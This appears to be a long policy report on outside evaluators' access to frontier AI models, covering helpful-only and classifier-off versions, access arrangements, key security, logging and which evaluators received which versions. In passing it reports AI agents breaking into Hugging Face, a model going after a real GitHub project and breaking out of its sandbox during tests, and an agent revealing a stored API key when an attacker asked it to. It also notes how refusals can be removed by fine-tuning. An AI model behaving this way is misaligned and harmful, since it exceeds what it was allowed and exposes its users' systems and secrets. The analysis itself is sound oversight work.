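A classifier-off model has clear advantages when it is enough for the evaluation. It has the same weights as the released model, so evaluators don't have to wonder whether special training has damaged its skills. It also still refuses harmful requests, which makes it less useful to a thief or a careless tester.

Evaluators can use the limits on the true score to decide whether they need a helpful-only version of the model. If a classifier-off model openly refuses 2% of the tasks in a test, those refusals can lower its score by at most 2 percentage points, which is acceptable unless the score is very close to a threshold. If it refuses 90%, as with the dangerous tasks in the invented example, the score is almost useless as a measure of skill, and the evaluator needs the helpful-only version. Evaluators should do this calculation separately for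 dangerous tasks, because a low average refusal rate can hide a high rate on those tasks. They should also read a sample of the answers to check for partial refusals.

How a task is framed affects whether evaluators need a helpful-only model. In figures from Anthropic's coding tool, Mythos 5.1 with its production classifiers off failed to assist with only 1.6% of the legitimate and ambiguous requests, such as scanning a network or testing a website for weaknesses. Evaluators can therefore measure those skills with a classifier-off model. The model refused nine times in ten when asked for malware and similar tools, so a test built from those requests would need a helpful-only version.

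In biology, harmless tasks can substitute for dangerous ones, as in Anthropic's RNA test. For Mythos 5, Anthropic also asked six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, to design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. The exercise didn't provoke refusals, so Anthropic could use the finished model. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

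Anthropic considered this the strongest single piece of evidence that the model might be approaching CB-2, and the version tested still refused harmful requests. Like the RNA test, the exercise gives only indirect evidence of skill with weapons. A helpful-only model is most useful for testing the parts of weapons work that have no harmless equivalent, such as evading DNA order screening.

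## How outside evaluators are given access

A developer that has made a helpful-only model has to decide how much access to give outside evaluators. This can range from only reading the developer's account of its own tests to receiving a copy of the weights. The table starts with the arrangement in which the developer shares the least.

| Arrangement | What evaluators learn | What they take on trust | What is exposed |
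|---|---|---|---|
| Review the developer's methods and results | Whether the tests were sound | That the records are accurate and complete | Internal documents and transcripts |
| Have the developer run their tests | A score on questions they designed | Which version took the test, and under what conditions | The evaluators' questions |
| Work on the developer's premises | How a result came about, with staff to ask | The developer's choice of records | Internal data and staff time |
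| Query the model remotely | What it can do in their own hands | The identity of the version and the privacy of their prompts | A working model that does not refuse |
| Hold the weights | Whatever their skill and computers allow | That the copy matches the product | The model itself, permanently |

### Reviewing the developer's methods and results

OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss because few organisations outside the major AI companies could have repeated its adversarial fine-tuning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes that training in two parts, the first of which was an added stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe requests and produced a helpful-only model. OpenAI had made the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent in the same way, so it trains refusals away in at least some of its models.

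The second part trained one copy of the model to be more skilled at biology, using a web browser and data from human experts. It trained another to be more skilled at hacking, using capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the trained copies still performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below "High", a danger threshold in its risk framework.

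The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read an early draft of the paper and descriptions of the training data, and had one hour to question the paper's authors. The test transcripts they saw came from a different model, o4-mini, which OpenAI had given the same kind of training. According to METR (2025), OpenAI considered only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days.

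METR made 17 recommendations, several of them about ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a flaw in that test could have decided whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training data that resembled the test and reported refusals separately from other failures.

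OpenAI acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It declined, for example, to let the model make several attempts on every test and keep the best one, because it expected little gain.

The reviewers could check how OpenAI measured the model but not the threshold for High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI described a holistic judgement. It later mentioned "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR also needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the review. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published one, saying that drafts are confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost a way to see how the paper's discussion of thresholds had changed.

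When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic provided the unredacted report and a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, answered written questions, and let METR interview key employees. An internal critique is useful to outsiders because it can reveal doubts that the finished report plays down. METR tried to mark the conclusions that rested on private evidence so that readers can tell which ones they cannot check.

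### Letting the developer run the tests

Evaluators can also write a test and have the developer run it. For example, OpenAI ran 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio on gpt-oss and several other models. This arrangement leaves the developer in full control of both the model and the test. During the gpt-oss review, OpenAI updated its out-of-date copy of a virology test after outsiders commented. Without a review, SecureBio might never have learned of such a mistake.

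*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that a developer could deliberately mislead evaluators. It could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another, or train a model to do well on the particular measure it knows the evaluators will use. The paper compares this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the engine behaved. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout.

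One proposed partial remedy is to give every model version an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators check that two results came from the same model without revealing anything about its design. With a helpful-only model, evaluators would also need the transcripts to check for leftover refusals.

### Working on the developer's premises

Evaluators working at the developer's own site can follow up what they find. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of one such visit. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. The visit was an investigation, but the same arrangement could be used for capability tests.

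The investigation was planned to last two days, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and raised their rate limits (caps on how much a user may send to a model in a given time) so they could analyse the material quickly. Because the transcripts were long and numerous, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The return visits let METR correct a mistake. It had taken a word in the agents' messages for a stage of a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that the word was an agent's name.

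OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine and could redact any non-public information from their report. It let them publish at most thirty verbatim excerpts of model reasoning, although their private report contained more than a hundred. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator who worked inside a developer's team for months would probably learn more but also feel these pressures more strongly.

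METR wants more access for thorough investigations than it had here. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that this access includes being able to run every model involved, interview staff, and run automated searches of the training data.

### Remote access, step by step

Most outside evaluators query a model through an API while it runs on the developer's servers. They can choose their own questions and follow up on surprising answers, and the weights stay on those servers.

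**Vetting.** By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are ready or intended for public release. It provides a helpful-only model when an evaluation requires one, under stricter security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that the developer and evaluator arrange security screening for the people involved and an assessment of the evaluator's defences before access begins. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its framework covers specialist firms and independent researchers but not government bodies.

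In November 2025, OpenAI published what it calls illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Confidential information includes the terms of the agreement, the tester's own work product, and whatever the tester learns about the company. The tester may use this information only to perform the agreed services. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. That excerpt uses different names for the parties, so it may come from a separate agreement, and the two-year limit may not apply to every tester.

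OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the findings. Evaluators also need a legal safe harbour, a promise that the developer will not punish them for breaking its usual terms of use. Asking a helpful-only model for a weapon design, for example, would normally breach those terms.

**Credentials.** The evaluator then receives an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account. Anyone who obtains the key can use the model. METR (2026) sorts its data and keys into four levels of sensitivity. The third level includes keys to unreleased models and to models without their production safeguards, and the fourth includes information such as a developer's training methods. METR restricts both levels to the staff who need them.

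In March 2026, an attacker stole one of METR's less sensitive keys, which gave access only to public models. A researcher had left the key on a personal cloud server where a fault had silently disabled the login, and the attacker got it by asking an AI agent running there to reveal it. The attacker used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR's separation of keys worked, because the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. But a similar lapse with a helpful-only key could have given an attacker three weeks with a model that doesn't refuse requests.

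METR missed the theft partly because its normal work uses so much computing that staff were used to frequent rate-limit errors when they tested unreleased models. The credits were also free, so no bill arrived to alert them. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and made its credentials expire sooner.

A developer can't solve this just by setting a low limit, because evaluators need many attempts to get a reliable result. To estimate a success rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, they need roughly

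n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

independent attempts. For a model that succeeds about half the time, that means 384 attempts for a margin of five percentage points and 2,401 for a margin of two. A sensible limit would therefore follow from the test plan, with an alert when use departs from it.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. The drawback of a longer window is that the developer may keep changing the model while evaluators are still testing an early snapshot.

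**Logging.** During the access window, the developer and the evaluators may each keep a record of what the evaluators ask and how the model replies. They often disagree about what the developer should keep, for reasons covered in the next part.

**End of access.** RUSI recommends credentials that expire automatically, a search for dormant accounts, and contracts that require the destruction of data. These steps remove credentials and data that a thief could use later, but they also make results harder to check. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication needs stable access to the same model even after a newer one has replaced it.

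**Publication.** OpenAI's published terms let testers use their work for non-commercial research but require written approval before they publish. Outputs of "Non-Public Models" are confidential, as is anything a tester discovers by using them. A version or snapshot of a model counts as non-public if it has not been "released to the general public" by the proposed publication date.

That confidentiality restriction may end for an ordinary pre-release model when it launches. A helpful-only version never launches, so the restriction, read literally, still covers its outputs after the finished product goes on sale. This gives OpenAI the most control over the results that best show what its model can do.

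OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, which all test frontier models, have published reports after such a review, so the terms do not amount to a ban on publishing. These examples can't show how often OpenAI withholds approval, since a refusal may never become public. METR partly addressed this problem in its Hugging Face report, which opens with a useful statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

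Hurel and colleagues group their recommended controls by the risk each addresses. The table below regroups the main ones by the stage when they apply.

| Stage | Technical controls | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | Access tiers that match the evaluator's clearance or task | Vetting, staff screening, security training | Assessment of the evaluator's security; legal protection for good-faith research |
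| During access | Multi-factor login, hardware security keys, the fewest permissions needed, isolated computing environments | Session logging and review, monitoring for unusual activity | Notice of breaches; prompt disclosure of dangerous capabilities to the developer |
| After access | Automatic expiry of credentials | Offboarding checklists, checks for continued access | End dates, destruction of data, a search for dormant accounts |

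RUSI makes developers responsible for the technical controls and both sides responsible for most of the others. The list is sensible, but it is based on expert judgement and established security practice. RUSI does not measure how well each control works for AI evaluations.

### Who keeps the records

Evaluators have good reasons to hide their prompts from the developer. If secret test questions enter a later model's training data, that model can score well from memory. Questions about weapons may be sensitive in themselves. An evaluator may also want to investigate awkward questions without the developer watching. But the developer wants to know that the evaluator is using the model only for the agreed purpose.

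Bucknall and colleagues express the conflict with sets. Let *P* be the information that a party wants to keep private and *R* the information that it requires from the other. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, a mutual privacy problem exists when both of these hold:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to withhold. The evaluator needs a helpful-only version of the model, which the developer would prefer not to share, and the developer needs evidence of proper use, which may reveal the evaluator's questions.

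Under zero data retention, the developer promises to keep no records of the evaluator's testing, which favours the evaluator. OpenAI has supplied it to outside testers "where needed", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator can verify that the promise is kept. They cite the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, who ran OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

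Zero data retention is riskier for the developer when the model is helpful-only. Without refusals or classifiers, monitoring is the last safeguard, and zero data retention removes much of it. A dishonest employee of the evaluator, or someone with a stolen key, could ask for help with a cyberattack and leave no transcript for the developer to find.

Developers could still monitor the amount and timing of use without reading any content. This might catch a thief who uses the model at odd hours or on a huge scale, but it would do little against an insider who hides ten dangerous requests among ten thousand test requests.

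The evaluator could instead keep a complete log and open it to the developer if something looks wrong. RUSI recommends making session logging a shared duty, which would allow this. The evaluator's questions would stay private in normal use, but the developer would have to trust the evaluator to keep the log honestly. The evaluator would also have to protect the dangerous answers in the log from theft.

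Bucknall and colleagues propose three longer-term solutions:

- **A trusted intermediary.** A neutral body would see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to surrender some control, and both sides would have to agree on whom to trust.
- **Cryptography.** Zero-knowledge proofs let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Existing proposals protect the developer's model and assume that the developer can see the whole audit. The researchers knew of no work that would prove to an evaluator that an API operator keeps no logs.
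- **Secure enclaves.** These are protected areas of a computer chip that shield data even from the machine's operator. In an early demonstration, both sides kept most of their secrets, but it handled only benchmark tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

Charnock and colleagues add that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that current enclaves require all parties to be online at once. Even a perfect enclave would solve only part of the problem with a helpful-only model, because hiding the prompts also hides misuse. The enclave would need an automated monitor inside it to report suspicious activity without revealing the rest, and both sides would have to accept the monitor's mistakes.

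Some people object that hiding an evaluator's work from the developer makes evaluations worse. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour had they known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues agree that developers often know best how to test their own models, but reply that a developer can offer most of that help by sharing more about the model, without watching the evaluator work. They think independence is worth the extra time an evaluator may spend rediscovering what the developer already knows.

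Until better tools exist, it seems reasonable for the developer to decide how much to log based on the type of test. A secret set of questions justifies zero data retention, ideally with a limited-scope access key that expires within days. A panel of biologists who invent scenarios as they go may have no test set to protect, so the developer can log their sessions with much less harm to the evaluation.

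### Handing over the weights

An evaluator who holds the weights can run any test in private, inspect the model's internal activity and retrain it. They also don't have to wonder how thoroughly the developer removed the refusals. About fifty examples were enough to remove most refusals from Llama 3, so anyone who receives the weights of an ordinary model may soon be able to make a helpful-only version.

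A developer that gives evaluators a copy of its model can't take it back, and loses every safeguard that depends on its own servers. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Relying on public information, Charnock and colleagues found no case as of January 2026 of outside evaluators testing a closed model with full access to its internals.

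Developers can offer much of this access without sending the weights, through an API that returns the model's internal activity or accepts instructions for retraining. Companies have already let some evaluators fine-tune models on data the evaluators provide. If the developer does not filter that data, an evaluator can use it to train away the model's refusals. Such access can therefore substitute for a ready-made helpful-only version, and it needs equally strict controls. Sharing the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word carries a different risk, because they can reveal details of the model's design.

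### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary because companies and evaluators describe access inconsistently. Their taxonomy separates access to the model, information about the model, and time. In their taxonomy, model access is "black-box" if evaluators can only send prompts and read the outputs, "grey-box" if they get limited access to the internals, and "white-box" if they get full access. The three access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine model access with information and time.

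| Level | Access to the model | Information, in brief | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, snapshots, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning, classifiers on or off | Training topics, system prompt, safeguards in place | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Everything in AL1, plus fine-tuning and word probabilities | Adds detailed evaluation methods and running settings | At least 20 business days |
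| AL3 | Everything in AL2, plus full access to internal activity and to the classifiers | Adds details of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

All three levels include helpful-only models. Only the list for AL1 names them, but AL2 and AL3 each require everything in the levels below. Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the European code, partly because the code's provision for monitoring after release calls for access to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

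The taxonomy puts a model without refusals at the lowest level because it ranks access by how much evaluators can see of the model's workings, and a helpful-only version reveals no more of these than the public one. But it gives much more help to someone with bad intentions. Access to log-probabilities on a model that still refuses would rank higher, at AL2, though it might be less useful to a terrorist. A developer that set its security by access level alone could therefore give a helpful-only model too little protection.

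RUSI's framework, by Hurel and colleagues, uses the same three access levels as the original taxonomy, but it describes AL1 as the ability to query a model and see its outputs, with basic documentation, and does not list helpful-only versions among the types of access. A developer that followed this description could claim to offer AL1 access without supplying a helpful-only model, even though the original taxonomy requires one. Hurel and colleagues also rate AL1 queries among the least risky kinds of access overall. That may be fair for a model with safeguards, but the rating shouldn't carry over to one without them.

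## Who has received safeguard-free versions

Developers sometimes name the outside evaluators who tested a model and sometimes describe the version they supplied, but they rarely publish both. This makes it hard to tell which evaluators received a helpful-only model and which received one with only its filters switched off.

### The company survey

A November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, records the highest level of technical access that each of eight developers had given any outside evaluator. The levels include an ordinary interface with filters on, an interface with filters disabled, and a "helpful-only" or base model with no filters and no harmlessness training.

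OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported sharing a helpful-only or base model. Google DeepMind only disabled the filters, so its version was a classifier-off model. Anthropic's entry lists early snapshots and zero data retention but doesn't specify whether the snapshots had safety training. The entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba read "Not Mentioned".

The survey's top category doesn't separate base models from helpful-only ones, although a base model is a much poorer guide to what the finished system can do. The survey also records only the highest level of access that anyone received. OpenAI listed all three kinds of access for GPT-5 but didn't say in its answer which evaluator got which.

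xAI reported that it released the same version of Grok 4 that went through its final round of safety tests. Nobody releases a helpful-only model to the public, so that final round must have used something else, and xAI didn't specify what outsiders did with the less restricted version. Z.ai named one partner, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a body under China's industry ministry, which tested for "general safety issues". Z.ai placed no limits on evaluators' queries and let them publish without its approval once the model was out. But it didn't identify CAICT as the recipient of its least restricted version.

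xAI and Google DeepMind reported the longest access, but neither named its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them to confirm it. xAI reported that at least one evaluator had access to its model for more than five weeks, and Google DeepMind reported a longest period of between three and five weeks. OpenAI named nine evaluators for GPT-5, none of whom had more than three weeks of continuous access before release, which is less than the European code's 20 business days.

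Private access matters less for Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai than for OpenAI or Anthropic, because researchers can download the weights of Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6 and remove the refusals themselves. But without access before release, they can't report a danger until the weights are already public.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a later edition published in July, adds the French developer Mistral and uses evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered its survey, which included six questions on outside testing before release. xAI did not answer it, so its claim to have shared a helpful-only or base model still depends on its 2025 answer.

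A panel of seven experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing", and gave xAI a D− and Z.ai an F in the same category. These grades also cover internal tests, human trials and bug bounties, so what the two companies said about access could still be true. But the grades suggest that supplying a permissive model is a small part of testing it well.

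### OpenAI's evaluators

The nine evaluators of GPT-5 had different jobs, and not all needed a model without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, SecureBio assessed biological risks with automated tests and manual red-teaming. Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular, simulated network attacks and tested whether the model could find and exploit software flaws. CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British government institutes, each examined the model's safeguards and its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities.

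METR looked at automated AI research, sabotage and whether the model could replicate itself without permission. Apollo Research tested for covert and deceptive actions. FAR.AI and a platform run by the security company Gray Swan attempted jailbreaks, while Microsoft's red team covered a broader range of harms.

A tester trying to break safeguards needs them switched on. Someone studying deception will usually also want safety training in place, because it may change how the model behaves. Apollo or Gray Swan could therefore have had suitable access without receiving a helpful-only version.

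OpenAI didn't name the cybersecurity and biosafety testers who had access to GPT-5 with and without mitigations, though SecureBio and Irregular fit the description. Its wording doesn't make clear whether the version without mitigations was a helpful-only model or one with its classifiers turned off. The description may not include the government institutes, because OpenAI describes its work with them separately.

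OpenAI states clearly that a panel of subject experts used helpful-only versions of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Its account doesn't include the panel members' names or how long they had access.

The government institutes had tested OpenAI's models before. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes joint testing in December 2024 by UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The US institute brought in cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and biologists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. Both institutes tested the model during a "limited period" before its release.

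On UK AISI's "apprentice"-level cyber tasks, o1 solved 36% of the challenges, while the best of the older comparison models solved 46%. The tested version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which the institutes tried to fix by adapting their software. Refusals may also have lowered the score, but readers can't tell because NIST's overview doesn't identify which safeguards the model had.

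UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, before its release in September 2026. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that AISI tested it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. AISI compared the results with those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had access to that model too.

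### Anthropic's evaluators

In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic confirms that outside evaluators sometimes test models without harmlessness training, which its entry in the 2025 survey left unclear. This doesn't establish which version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 UK AISI and Apollo Research received for their tests in 2025.

Deloitte, the consultancy, is the only outside organisation the card names whose specialists used a helpful-only version. It ran a red-teaming panel on biological weapons, and Anthropic says the red-teaming of Mythos 5 in this area used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The panel judged Mythos 5 more capable overall than Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic had launched in April, with more realistic plans and better self-criticism.

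Other outsiders worked with the finished Mythos 5. Frontier Design, for example, ran the exercise on protecting rice from a fungus. METR tested how well the model could automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 had not crossed the relevant threshold. The card's summary doesn't specify which version METR used.

UK AISI has the longest public history with Anthropic's models. Describing this work in September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). It said they also had early safeguards and classifier data to help them find ways around the protections, and that it changed its defences in response to what they found. Some of those configurations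 may have been helpful-only, but the description is too general to confirm this.

AISI had access to Anthropic's first Mythos model when it launched in April 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro calls that model Mythos 5, but the model launched in April was Mythos Preview. By June, AISI had tested Mythos 5 itself for cyber skills, resistance to jailbreaks and alignment.

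AISI's best-documented access came in July, during the cyber test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Anthropic said the safeguards used with its general-release models were disabled. Ticong adds that AISI had deliberately disabled the developer's cyber safeguards and enabled internet access. Both accounts describe a model with its classifiers turned off, and neither mentions that safety training was removed.

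Many more people now have trusted-access versions. Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that organisations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Claude Enterprise customers can also use it through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, without joining the cyber programme.

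In December Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified cybersecurity teams in the US public sector through an Amazon cloud region for government work. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in an earlier pilot found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July. The participants supplied that figure, and Anthropic didn't publish how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many had been fixed.

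The contractor Booz Allen, one of those participants, says that a single analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in 12 days. Such customers may learn a lot about what the model can do, but counting them as recipients of helpful-only models would greatly exaggerate how widely developers have shared such models.

### The recipients by developer

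An asterisk marks a version that only the developer has described. "Unclear" and "not given" refer to the sources named in the same row. Where the survey gives the longest access any evaluator had, others may have had less.

| Developer | Recipient | Model | Date | Version received | Length of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | From 22 September 2025 | Unclear; early snapshot | About a week or less | Future of Life Institute; Charnock and colleagues |
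| Anthropic | Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | Unclear; pre-release snapshot | About a week or less | Future of Life Institute; Charnock and colleagues |
| Anthropic | UK AISI | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Unclear | Not given | ITPro |
| Anthropic | Deloitte panel | Mythos 5 | By June 2026 | Helpful-only* | Not given | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Frontier Design exercise | Mythos 5 | By June 2026 | Finished model; filter settings unclear* | 16 hours | Anthropic |
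| Anthropic | METR | Mythos 5 | By June 2026 | Unclear from the card's summary | Not given | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | UK AISI | Mythos 5 | July 2026 | Classifier-off | Not given | Kumari; Ticong |
| Anthropic | UK AISI | Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | None before release | None | ITPro |
| Anthropic | UK AISI, METR, Frontier Design | Model behind Mythos 5.2 | By November 2026 | Unclear | Not given | Help Net Security |
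| Anthropic | Verified customers | Mythos 5.2 | From November 2026 | Trusted-access | Continuing | Help Net Security; unwire.hk |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed outside groups | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Classifier-off* | Longest: 3–5 weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI | US AI Safety Institute and UK AISI | o1 | By December 2024 | Unclear | "Limited period" | NIST |
| OpenAI | Unnamed expert panel | ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | 2025 | Helpful-only* | Not given | OpenAI |
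| OpenAI | Cyber and biosafety testers, probably including SecureBio and Irregular | GPT-5 | 2025 | Unclear; with and without mitigations* | Longest: 2–3 weeks | OpenAI; Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI | CAISI, UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research | GPT-5 | 2025 | Unclear | Longest: 2–3 weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI | UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | Classifier-off | Not given | The Next Web |
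| xAI | Unnamed evaluators | Grok 4 | 2025 | Helpful-only or base* | Longest: over 5 weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| Z.ai | Unclear; CAICT is the only tester named | GLM-4.6 | 2025 | Helpful-only or base* | Not given | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No entry | Llama 4, R1, Qwen3-Max | 2025 | No entry | No entry | Future of Life Institute |

In the table, only Deloitte and OpenAI's panel of unnamed experts clearly received a helpful-only model. Government institutes probably have too, given how Anthropic described its work with them in 2025, but the entries that identify the version these institutes received describe models with classifiers turned off.

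### How Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give the model to UK AISI for testing before release, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

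The news alarmed people inside the institute and the British government. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the newspaper's report, relays a government source's concern that AISI might no longer receive the most advanced models. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the American government's request, but had no confirmation. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, replied publicly that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra.

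Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times. In its launch announcement, it had said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It had also said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

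This describes the restriction but doesn't explain it. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet AISI was allowed to test it. Reserving a model for American customers therefore didn't necessarily exclude a foreign government's testers.

Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched two days earlier. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request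 to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Politico reported, according to Mint, that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request when it withheld Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated outright that the request had led Anthropic to stop the British review. This is the most likely explanation because it fits both the American-only launch and Anthropic's statement about coordinating wider access with Washington.

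However, AISI tested Astra before its release that same month, which seems inconsistent with a policy covering every new frontier model. American authorities may have finished reviewing Astra early enough for OpenAI to share it, or the government may have applied the policy unevenly. Anthropic could also have had its own reasons. AISI's July test had recently gone wrong, leading Anthropic to pause some external cyber evaluations, but none of the reports links that pause to the decision on Mythos 5.1.

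#### What AISI lost

Once Fable 5.1 was public, AISI could study much of the ordinary behaviour it shares with Mythos 5.1 without Anthropic's help. But AISI couldn't use Fable to measure the new model's hacking skills, because Fable routes cybersecurity requests to an older model.

The testers also lost the chance to test before launch. As Ticong notes, testers can still find problems after a launch, but too late for the developer to change its safeguards before the public uses the model. AISI's earlier work had led Anthropic to make such pre-launch changes.

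The reports don't specify which version AISI would otherwise have received. AISI's previous test had used a model with its classifiers off, so the episode shouldn't be described as a refusal to share a helpful-only version in particular. Anthropic let domain experts use a helpful-only snapshot in its own tests. The restriction on AISI seems to have depended on which country the testers worked for rather than on how many safeguards the model had.

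#### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. According to LBC, the reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

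Narayan said the next day that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he didn't list all the models, so his statement doesn't show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. He also didn't specify which version of Gemini the institute had. When asked about continued access, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

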